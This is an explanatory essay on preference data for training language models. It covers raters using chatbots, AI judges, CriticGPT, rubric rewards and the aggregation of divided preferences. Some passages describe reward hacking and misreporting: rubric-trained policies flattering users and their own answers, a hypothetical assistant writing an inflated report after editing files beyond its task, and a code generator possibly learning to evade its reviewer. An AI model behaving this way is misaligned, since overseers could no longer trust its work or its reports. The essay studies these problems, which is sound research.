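A rater can save time by pasting both responses into a chatbot and copying its verdict. The company then unknowingly gets AI feedback while paying for human feedback. If several raters use the same chatbot, their ratings will share its biases, and adding more raters won't correct them.

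The best-known measurements of how often crowd workers use language models come from writing tasks. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model when asked to summarise medical abstracts. A follow-up study, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), put the rate at about 30% when workers received no instructions about using a model. Asking them not to use one and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half.

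These figures are poor estimates for preference raters in 2026. Chatbots are now better and more familiar, which could raise the rate. But comparing two responses takes only a click, so a chatbot saves less typing than it does when the task is to write a summary.

The usual quality checks can make the problem worse. A chatbot will probably get hidden questions with obvious answers right and give similar verdicts on repeated items. Peer-prediction payments could even reward raters for using the same one. Blocking copy and paste helps, as does paying enough for people to read the material. A company that allows AI assistance should record which judgments used it, so that it can analyse them separately. (The next section covers AI judges and critiques used openly.)

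### A cheap set of checks

Ghafouri and colleagues describe how a company can test raters by showing them some items twice. Suppose 20 people each make 100 comparisons a week. The company gives each person six more per week: two repeated pairs, two reworded pairs and two pairs with the order swapped. This increases the number of comparisons by 6% and costs about $30,000 over the six-week contract.

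| Second showing | What a changed answer may reveal | What this check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Same pair in the same order, at least 20 items later | Inattention, or no real preference | Someone who always clicks the same side |
| Same request in different words, with the same two responses | A judgment that depends on the wording | Someone who consistently misunderstands the criteria |
| Same pair with left and right swapped | Clicking by position, or reading too little | A consistent bias towards length or a confident tone |

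The plain repeats provide the baseline for the other two checks. If raters give the same verdict on 85% of plain repeats but only 70% of swapped pairs, the order probably accounts for the 15-point difference. Someone who always clicks the left-hand response scores 100% on plain repeats and 0% on swapped ones. For the reworded items, two people should first confirm that each new request means the same as the original, since a difference in meaning could justify a different answer. Showing an item early in a shift and again near the end would also help the company look for fatigue.

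After six weeks, each rater has judged 12 plain repeats. If the company investigates anyone who matches their earlier answer on six or fewer, it will catch about 61% of raters who choose at random and wrongly suspect about 0.5% of those who match their earlier answers 85% of the time. Twelve items are too few to rank the careful raters or set their pay. The team's 240 repeats are a much better guide to whether the task itself is confusing.

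None of these checks would reveal a consistent misunderstanding of the criteria, so the company should also ask a few raters to talk through their decisions during the first week, while it can still change the instructions.

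## Can AI judges assist or replace human raters?

The company could also use a language model openly. The model might point out B's eleven rewritten files to a rater, who then compares the repairs. It might score both repairs itself against criteria that the company's engineers have written. Or it might choose the better repair without a rater, following only a general instruction.

### Helping a person judge

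OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes code reviews, to assist human raters. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors then ranked several reviews of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they agreed with one another more than when they ranked reviews of unaltered code. OpenAI then used the rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

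CriticGPT caught many more of the hidden bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and partly because they didn't know particular libraries. On naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's review to a person's 63% of the time.

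CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs than people did. People working alone raised the fewest false alarms and trivial complaints, followed by people working with CriticGPT, CriticGPT alone, and ordinary ChatGPT, which raised the most. Reviews by people working with CriticGPT were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own. These contractors started from its draft and often deleted comments, but they added comments less often.

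According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), people with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60% of the time. That figure is the share of comparisons in which contractors preferred the assisted review, so it doesn't show that assisted raters reach correct verdicts more often. McAleese and colleagues tested correctness separately. Without running any code, contractors had 20 minutes to identify which of two solutions to a hard programming puzzle passed the tests. Critiques from an early version of CriticGPT did not help significantly.

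In another test, CriticGPT looked for faults in ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless". When it found one, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had found a problem.

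CriticGPT worked on short pieces of code and could not look through a whole project, so it would have been little use for finding B's extra edits. OpenAI's later reviewer can read the whole project and run the code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they accepted missing some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a noisy tool. They want each comment to have a positive expected value:

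P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a real bug saves the maintainer 30 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment with a 60% chance of being right saves 9 minutes on average (18 − 5 − 4), while one with a 20% chance wastes 7 (6 − 5 − 8).

At OpenAI, programmers change their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. This is encouraging but imperfect evidence that the comments are accurate, since people sometimes make a harmless change to satisfy a reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using the same model to advise people and to supply a training reward, because false alarms are more acceptable in training if the model catches more mistakes.

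### More accurate or only more confident?

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) measured how AI assistance affects raters' accuracy. Raters judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were factually correct, and the researchers compared their verdicts with labels from high-quality raters. Nine groups saw different versions of an AI fact-checker's output, which could include its search results, quotations from web pages, reasoning, verdict and confidence. A tenth group worked without help.

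The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence. Accuracy improved significantly only when raters saw search results with selected quotations, rising from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the fact-checker's verdict was right, raters who saw this evidence were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than unaided raters. Also showing them the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but made raters significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

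The benefit disappeared as raters gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of people, unaided raters' accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped them significantly on the difficult sentences, and seeing the fact-checker's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. A company that tests an assistant on new raters should therefore test it again a few weeks later.

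People's confidence can also grow much faster than their accuracy. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people reviewed a model's answers and then its critiques of answers. A small model answered 46.1% of mathematics questions from China's college entrance exam correctly. People were right 53.1% of the time when they reviewed its answers and 56.3% when they reviewed its critiques. These results suggest that reviewing is easier than answering, but the gain of 3 points between the two kinds of review is modest. With a larger model, people's average confidence on the mathematics task rose from 2.19 to 3.63 over the successive stages.

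### Judging by written principles

Anthropic's researchers used a model to apply written principles in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The method has four steps:

1. **Critique.** A model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful request, such as one for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers then ask it to explain what is wrong with its answer under a principle drawn at random from a list of 16.
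2. **Revision.** The model rewrites the answer to fix the problem, and repeats the process with other principles. The researchers train a new model to imitate the revised answers.
3. **AI comparisons.** The new model writes two answers to each harmful request. A judge model reads both, along with one of the principles, and chooses between them. The probabilities it gives to the two choices become the label, so the label might be 80–20 instead of a plain vote.
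4. **Training.** The rest is ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model learns from these labels as well as from people's comparisons of helpfulness.

When the judge reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, so the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% label corresponds to a score gap of only ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The limit keeps an overconfident judge from driving the scores far apart.

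People still did much of the work. They wrote many of the harmful requests and supplied about 135,000 comparisons of helpfulness, which were used alongside about 183,000 AI comparisons of harmlessness. The researchers wrote the principles (a later section covers who has the standing to do so). Coyne observes that if raters act only as extensions of the designers, the designers have no reason not to overrule them. An AI judge that applies the designers' principles is in much the same position, and its agreement with the designers is not independent evidence that they are right.

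Crowdworkers found the model trained on AI feedback less harmful than models trained on human judgments of harm, and about as helpful. Part of its advantage may have come from new instructions that told the crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one. The earlier models had learned from raters who often rewarded evasion. When trained too long on the AI feedback, the model also began adding stock reassurances to its answers, telling people that they were valued and cared for.

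### Turning a rubric into a reward

A general principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" gives a judge little help with the invoicing job. A rubric can list what matters for that particular request. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculate a reward from one by having a judge model mark each criterion as met (c = 1) or not met (c = 0), then taking a weighted average:

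reward = sum of (w × c) / sum of w

Here w is the weight of each criterion. A short rubric for the invoicing job might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices show the right due date in 31-day months | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| The assistant changed only files that the request concerns | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| The report covers every change | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| The report states what the assistant did not check | 1 | 1 | 0 |
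| **Reward** | | 12/12 = 1 | 5/12 = 0.42 |

The unit tests gave both repairs the same reward, but the rubric scores A 0.58 higher than B. Under the KL-penalised objective with β = 0.25, ideal training would multiply the odds of A over B by about 10.

A weighted average also allows one quality to make up for another. Suppose repair C leaves the due date wrong, but changes only one file and has an accurate report. It scores 7/12, or 0.58, and beats B, even though B fixed the invoices. The company could prevent this by giving 0 to any repair that fails the unit tests and using the other criteria only to rank the repairs that pass.

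*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes other ways to combine the two kinds of reward. One project used verifiable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions, and got better results than with either alone. Another used rubrics to penalise mathematical solutions that reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning.

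Gunjal and colleagues had language models write the rubrics for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. For each question, the model received a reference answer and wrote an average of 7.5 criteria. It labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. In another version, called implicit aggregation, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10.

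For training, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o mini scored them, and reinforcement learning used the scores to update the model. The implicit version generally worked better than the version with fixed weights. A generic rubric applied to every question did worse than rubrics written for each question.

### What rubric training achieved

The medical tests used HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations about health and more than 48,000 criteria written by physicians (262 of them, from 60 countries). Each criterion can add or subtract up to 10 points. Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 of the conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

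| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's 1–10 score, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's 1–10 score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics written by a model did as well as the physicians' rubrics, but only when the model had a good answer to work from. Without one, its rubrics were barely better than showing the judge a reference answer and asking for a score. Gunjal and colleagues call even their weakest rubric method significantly better than that baseline, but the difference in this table is 0.3 points.

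GPT-4o mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the main tests, so some of the gains may come from learning what that model tends to accept. This is less of a concern for the results on a multiple-choice science test, where the best rubric method scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than training on the judge's score alone.

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a similar method in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They turned each instruction into a checklist, had an AI judge score every item, and used small programs for items that code could check. They then used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on answers that scored higher and lower on the checklist. Of the methods they tried, only this one improved the model on all five benchmarks, with a 3-point gain on Arena Hard. The title is broader than the evidence, since they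 compared their checklists with a few existing reward models, mostly on instruction-following tests.

### Satisfying the rubric without doing better

A policy can earn points on a rubric without improving its work. Suppose the AI judge reads only the assistants' reports. Assistant B could write that all twelve files handle dates, that the report covers every change, and that it did not check the tax module. The judge might then mark all four criteria as met, raising B's reward from 0.42 to 1, even though B still rewrote eleven unrelated files. Giving the judge the list of changed files would prevent this, but faults that nobody thought to include in the rubric would still go unpenalised.

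*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) reports that policies trained on rubrics learned to open by praising the user's question and to praise their own answers. The researchers added a separate rubric to penalise these habits. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that overoptimisation starts among the best answers. A simple rubric can separate bad answers from good ones, but it can't identify the excellent ones once most answers meet every criterion. They had a model compare pairs of strong answers and add criteria that captured the differences, which reduced overoptimisation.

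Poorly worded criteria can also reward the wrong thing. One of Gunjal and colleagues' sample questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the problem too fast is risky. The researchers say they phrase pitfalls as mistakes avoided, so that meeting one earns points. But the pitfall in this sample rubric describes the mistake itself, reading in part, "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". A judge that read this literally would give the 0.9 to an answer that recommended the full dose and left out the warning.

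This may be an isolated error, but it fits their finding that removing all the pitfalls left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that writing useful pitfalls takes the experience to predict which mistakes a model will make. An expert could find both kinds of problem cheaply by reading a sample of the rubrics.

### Letting the model choose

Replacing the rater altogether saves the most money. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), from Google, estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. The study trained models on each kind of label and had people evaluate the results:

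| Result | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to those of the starting model | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to those of the starting model | 64% | 63% |
| Replies to risky prompts judged harmless | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, people liked the two sets of summaries equally. The AI judge's choices matched the human labels on summaries about 78% of the time, close to how often people agreed with one another in the studies described earlier. The human labels came from existing public datasets, so the experiment shows that AI labels can match ordinary crowdsourced ones, but not that they can match labels from experts whom a company has carefully selected and instructed.

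High agreement can also hide the mistakes that matter most. More labels don't cancel out errors that are all in the same direction, whether the raters are humans or AIs. An AI judge that consistently favours confident reports like B's would therefore teach the reward model to favour them too.

Even when a model supplies every label, people usually write many of the requests. Lambert names this as one of the main remaining uses of human data, since the requests determine which topics the policy is trained on. People also choose the judge, write its instructions and decide whether the trained model is good enough to release.

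### Order, style and shared mistakes

AI judges share some human biases, including a preference for longer answers, and have some of their own. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether the order of two answers affected a judge's verdict by showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and an early version of Claude in 24%. Lee and colleagues found that larger judges were less affected by order. Their largest judge chose the same position after the answers were swapped in 18% of cases, and their smallest did so in 56%. These are old models, but the remedy is simple enough to use with any judge. Developers can run every comparison in both orders and average the results, or treat a reversal as a tie.

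Judges may also prefer their own writing. In Zheng and colleagues' data, GPT-4's answers won about 10 percentage points more often when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were, and Claude's won about 25 points more often when Claude was. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference, and the researchers thought their evidence was too limited to settle the question. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, trained models to recognise their own summaries and found that the better a model became at this, the more it favoured them. If a judge prefers its own style, training on its verdicts will make the policy write more like the judge, and the judge will then score the policy higher even if its answers are otherwise no better.

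Mistakes that the judge shares with the policy are more serious. Suppose the policy answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. A judge whose verdicts are right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the policy's, would reject 16 of the 20 wrong answers. A judge with exactly the same false beliefs as the policy would also be right 80% of the time, but it would accept all 100 answers, including the 20 wrong ones.

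Using another company's model as the judge reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. OpenAI's code reviewer and code generator use the same underlying model. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the generator is learning to evade the reviewer, but say they have no clean way to measure it. Programmers act on 46% of the reviewer's comments on code the generator wrote and 53% of its comments on code people wrote.

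### Sending only some items to people

A company can use AI judges for some items and people for others. Jain and colleagues' AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unaided people. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, about 15% of the total, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote. Giving those sentences to people produced a net gain of about 30 correct verdicts and raised total accuracy to 89.3%.

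Accuracy reached 91.3% when raters also saw the fact-checker's evidence. Some of that increase probably came from practice, because many of these raters could have taken part in earlier rounds. Practised raters later reached 90.3% without assistance. The researchers also chose the confidence cutoff after seeing which values worked best on the same sentences, so the gain would probably be smaller on new sentences.

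Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preferences*, chose comparisons for human labeling by their expected effect on training. They collected both human and AI labels for 10,000 comparisons and trained reward models on many mixtures of the two. They then trained a second model to predict a reward model's performance from the features of its mixture, and used it to decide which comparisons people should label. Reward models trained on the best mixtures scored 7 to 13 points higher on RewardBench than those trained on human or AI labels alone. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns.

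If the company has an AI judge rate all 12,000 comparisons and sends human raters only the 1,800 the judge is least confident about, the human labels will cost about $76,000 instead of $500,000. This works only if the judge is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. If B's report fools the judge completely, the judge will be confident in its wrong rating and no person will see the comparison.

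The company should therefore also have people check a random sample of the confident verdicts. Checking 200 would cost $8,400. If the judge is wrong about 5% of the confident verdicts, that sample should contain about ten errors, but if it is wrong about only 0.5%, there is a 37% chance that the sample will contain none. The checkers also need to see the changed files, or B's report may mislead them as well.

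### When nobody can check the answer

Each of these arrangements needs someone or something that can recognise a good answer. Suppose Assistant B claims that its rewrite will prevent all future date errors, and Assistant A makes no such claim. The maintainer can't verify B's claim, and an AI judge that reads the code may not be able to either. If the maintainer and the judge both prefer B, their agreement shows only that the claim sounds plausible.

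Tests of AI reviewers have the same limit. Trębacz and colleagues measured how many bugs their reviewer could find out of a set that people had already confirmed. If the reviewer reports something new, the test can't show whether it is a real bug, so a person has to investigate. McAleese and colleagues used programming puzzles with known answers, but neither the contractors nor the critic could reliably find the faults without running the tests.

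The company can sometimes break such a claim into parts that someone can check. For example, it could run B's code on ten years of past invoices, or wait a year and count the errors. If neither is possible, it can leave the claim out of the reward. Raters would need permission to say they can't judge it. Jain and colleagues offered that option, but asked people to avoid it and counted it as a wrong answer.

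## Whose judgments should count, and as what?

Some disagreements would remain even if every rater could check every fact. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) use the message "I'm struggling with a loss" to show how the right chatbot reply can depend on a person's values. Some users want the chatbot to affirm their faith, while others want secular comfort, such as a reminder that healing takes time. A mixed reply could offer both. A company that trains on ratings has to decide whom to ask about these replies, and whether those people should apply its policy, tell it something it doesn't know, or make the decision themselves.

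### Three roles for a rater

Coyne describes three roles that raters can play. Under extension, raters answer as the designers would, which lets a company cover more cases than its own staff have time for. Under evidence, their answers help the company learn a fact or what a community thinks. Under authority, the company has a reason to follow their decision because of whom they represent, even if it thinks they are wrong.

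For the grieving user, each role would lead to a different project:

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check the work | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who reproduce the company's own rulings | Which reply best fits our policy on religion? | Agreement with the company's answers | Majority vote, with dissent treated as error |
| Evidence about a fact | Bereavement counsellors | Given what you know, which reply is more likely to help? | Agreement among the counsellors | Usually a majority vote |
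| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people here find this reply appropriate? | Whether the sample matches the population | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the chatbot bring up faith unasked? | Whether the selection was fair and the group independent | A rule that the losing side can accept as fair |

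The same vote would also mean different things depending on the raters' role. Suppose 55% of 1,000 raters choose the secular reply over the religious one. If they were applying a company policy that favours secular replies, the other 45% would have made mistakes. If they were counsellors judging which reply helps more, the vote could be strong evidence, provided their errors were independent. If they were a sample of the public, the company would learn that the public is split, and would lose that information if it recorded only the winner. If they had the authority to decide, 55% might be enough to settle the matter.

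A lone contractor has no authority over what a chatbot tells everyone else. Coyne argues that a group can gain some authority if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the company agrees to follow their decisions. A company that advertises public input but overrules the answers it dislikes may appear to share responsibility for the chatbot's behaviour while keeping control.

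Early projects gave raters different roles. OpenAI's researchers wrote that InstructGPT was learning their own preferences, and they screened contractors for agreement with them, so the contractors' role was extension. Anthropic's researchers let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not filter them by agreement, which Coyne classifies as evidence. But they also discussed hard cases with the workers on Slack, which made the workers' judgments less independent. Coyne suggests, without testing the idea, that vague instructions leave raters unsure which role they have, and that this may partly explain why they often disagree.

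Coyne's advice to split annotation into dimensions lets a company choose what role people's judgments play in each one. People with relevant knowledge would judge whether a medication dose is correct. A sample of the community would judge whether quoting an offensive song lyric is acceptable. The company could set the chatbot's tone itself, since it owns the product and no fact settles the question. For political controversies, such as whether the chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election, Coyne recommends giving a panel authority. He accepts that who won is a matter of fact but thinks the decision to refuse to answer needs democratic input. This is risky because the panel could vote for the chatbot to withhold a well-established fact.

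Splitting the task also leaves open how much each part should count when the parts conflict. Coyne says someone has to choose a role for that decision too.

### What pooling does to a divided group

Suppose the company decides to find out what the public wants, and a representative sample ranks the three replies as follows:

| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
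| 55% | Secular | Mixed | Religious |
| 45% | Mixed | Religious | Secular |

A majority prefers the secular reply to each of its rivals, by 55 to 45 both times. But everyone prefers the mixed reply to the religious one, which gives the mixed reply the highest average win rate:

- Mixed: (45% + 100%) / 2 = 72.5%
- Secular: (55% + 55%) / 2 = 55%
- Religious: (45% + 0%) / 2 = 22.5%

If the company compares every pair equally often and fits one Bradley–Terry score to each reply, the mixed reply scores about 0.53 points higher than the secular one. That gap predicts that the mixed reply would win 63% of their direct comparisons, but it wins 45%.

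*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that this happens in general. With unlimited, evenly sampled comparisons, a single fitted score ranks options by their average win rate, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. This applies whenever there is "hidden context", meaning information that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can pass over an option that beats every rival head to head, as the secular reply does here.

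Passing over the majority's favourite isn't necessarily a mistake. Here the favourite is the secular reply, which 45% of people rank last, while nobody ranks the mixed reply last. Suppose everyone values their first choice at 1, their second at 0.5 and their last at 0. The mixed reply is then worth 0.725 on average and the secular reply 0.55. But if the secular group values the mixed reply at just 0.1, the mixed reply's average falls to 0.505 and the secular reply is better. The rankings are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which reply would do more good.

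The winner also depends on which comparisons the company collects. Without the religious reply, the secular reply beats the mixed reply 55–45, although nobody has changed their mind. With the religious reply included, the secular reply still gets the highest score if the company compares it with the mixed reply more than 4.5 times as often as it compares each of the other pairs.

Raters who understand the method can exploit it by misreporting their preferences. If the secular group falsely claimed to prefer the religious reply to the mixed one, the mixed reply's average win rate would drop to 45% and the secular reply would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that RLHF gives raters an incentive to do this. An organised group of users might act on that incentive, though a contractor paid by the hour may not care enough to bother.

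No other voting rule would avoid all such problems. Lambert cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem that no rule for combining individual rankings into a collective one can satisfy a few basic conditions of fairness all at once. Training a chatbot also differs from an election in having no fixed list of candidates. The model can write an enormous number of replies, and the set that people compare changes as it learns.

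### How much pooling can cost

Learning what most users prefer can do serious harm when a few people care a great deal about the outcome. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions learns from its users' feedback. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention it less, which slightly helps most users and badly hurts the students who need it.

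Suppose the grant advice is worth 1 to the 20% of students with low incomes, another tip is worth 0.1 to the 80% with high incomes, and each is worth nothing to the other group. The grant advice is worth more on average (0.20 versus 0.08), but if all students chose whichever was worth more to them, 80% would choose the tip.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study a less extreme case in which people choose inconsistently when they care little. Each person chooses option x over option y with probability:

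σ( β · [value of x − value of y] )

Here β measures how consistently people choose, not the strength of the KL penalty, and all values lie between 0 and 1. With β = 5, low-income students choose the grant advice 99% of the time, but high-income students choose the tip only 62% of the time, so the overall vote is almost exactly even. People's inconsistency helps the minority because it partly reflects how much they care. But the grant advice still only ties with a tip worth less than half as much.

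If there were hundreds of equally minor tips, they would all tie with the grant advice and with one another. A training method given one anonymous vote from each student could not identify the valuable option.

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by distortion, the best achievable average value divided by the average value of the policy that training produces, in the worst case. When each person makes one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

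(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is about 1.08 for β = 1 and 2.5 for β = 5. At β = 5, even the best method might deliver only 40% of the achievable value. More comparisons won't help if each comes from a different person, but several from the same person might, because they could show whether that person has unusual needs.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other policy equally close to the starting model. In the grief example, this policy would always give the secular reply if it could move any distance from the starting model. RLHF and DPO have weaker guarantees. Without a KL limit, the upper bound on their distortion at β = 5 is 6.4, though the true worst case may be lower.

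With a KL limit, the worst case for RLHF grows exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with one very popular reply and two others that raters mostly compare with it. The scores fit these common comparisons well but rank the other two replies in the wrong order. If the starting model almost never writes the popular reply, the KL limit keeps that reply rare, and training favors the worse of the other two.

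The researchers don't know whether RLHF can do this badly when the comparisons come from the starting model's own replies, which is closer to what developers recommend. Their results are for worst cases, so they don't show how much value real chatbots lose. But the researchers apply the same warning to Chatbot Arena, which fits one score per model to votes from people with very different tasks. Its top-ranked model could be less useful on average than one ranked below it.

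### What large surveys found

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links feedback to the individual people who gave it. Its 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries and included samples chosen to match the populations of the UK and the US. Participants answered questions about themselves and about how a chatbot should behave. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers didn't define a good reply, and they asked participants to have some conversations about their values and some about controversial subjects.

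Participants largely agreed that chatbots should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether a chatbot should reflect their own values, which received an average rating of 54, with answers spread widely on both sides. The qualities people said they wanted were only weakly related to those they later gave as reasons for choosing a reply. The researchers suggest that the conversations, the models or the task design may have caused this mismatch.

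In PRISM, participants' backgrounds had some effect on which topics they raised, but every topic attracted a varied group. Participants wrote their own prompts, so the dataset can't easily show how different people judge the same reply. They all spoke English, and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, avoided the first problem by showing many people the same replies. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples matched to each country's population. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts in a local language and chose among four replies to each. One reply came from a Llama model, and the researchers had selected the other three to express opposite values or a balance between them. In most sets of replies, these values came from one of two scales used in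 research on world values. One scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from physical and economic security to self-expression.

In every country, people's average choices clustered around the balanced replies, but many people leaned clearly in each direction. A separate chatbot for each country would therefore still suit many users badly. Some of the spread may reflect unstable answers rather than different values, since each person's position on a scale came from only about seven prompts.

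The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and used GPT-4o to classify the replies. On replies the researchers had written or selected themselves, GPT-4o agreed with their labels 80–91% of the time. In English, nearly all the models' scores leaned towards secular values and self-expression, in a region that contained only 41% of people's scores. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly. In Hindi, some leaned towards traditional values and security.

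This uniformity limits what models can learn from preference data. Developers usually generate the candidate replies with language models, and people can't choose a religious reply if none of the candidates is religious. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four replies from one model in the usual way, the set included a traditional one 15% of the time on average. Asking the model to write four replies "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

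The change made a large difference to training. The researchers used GPT-4o to label comparisons according to a chosen set of values, then tried to train models towards those values. With ordinary candidates, the trained models beat the originals about as often as expected by chance. With the more varied candidates, they won about 70–90% of the time. GPT-4o both labelled the data and scored the results, so this shows that varied candidates make values easier to learn, but not that real users would be happier.

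Zhang and colleagues used the varied candidates to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on a single prompt. The typical rater had 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, which provides more data for training a personal model.

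### Keeping the disagreement in the score

One alternative to a single score is a range of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to predict both an average score, μ, and a spread, s, for each reply. The chance of preferring A to B becomes:

Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given value. A developer can take a wide spread as a sign that hidden context, such as who the rater was, strongly affects how people judge the reply.

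The researchers tested this on Anthropic's data, which combines separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful reply on 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Predicting distributions did not lower this rate by itself, but judging each reply by the bottom 1% of its distribution lowered it to 20.3% with the bell-curve version and 13.4% with a version that could learn other shapes. Accuracy at predicting which reply raters found more helpful fell from 68.2% to about 66%.

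Such caution suits replies that might be dangerous, but it would be a mistake in the Pell Grant example. If a bell-curve model learned the illustrative values exactly, the grant advice would have an average of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.40, while the minor tip would have an average of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.04. The bottom 1% of values would fall below about −0.73 for the grant advice and −0.01 for the tip, so the cautious rule would choose the tip. It penalises the grant advice because a few students value it much more than everyone else does.

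A bell curve also has only one peak, so it can't represent two camps with opposite views. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) use a network that gradually turns random numbers into possible scores for a reply. Repeating this many times produces a distribution that can have any shape. Replies that people disagreed about more had distributions with more separate peaks. But for ordinary training, the researchers averaged the sampled scores into one number. A developer who does this may get a more accurate score, but still has to decide what a divided group should receive.

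### Personal reward models

A company could instead score responses differently for each user. Training a separate reward model for everyone would take too many comparisons, so *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) treats each person's reward as a weighted mixture of a few shared reward functions. The shared functions come from everyone's comparisons, so a new user's comparisons only have to determine the weights.

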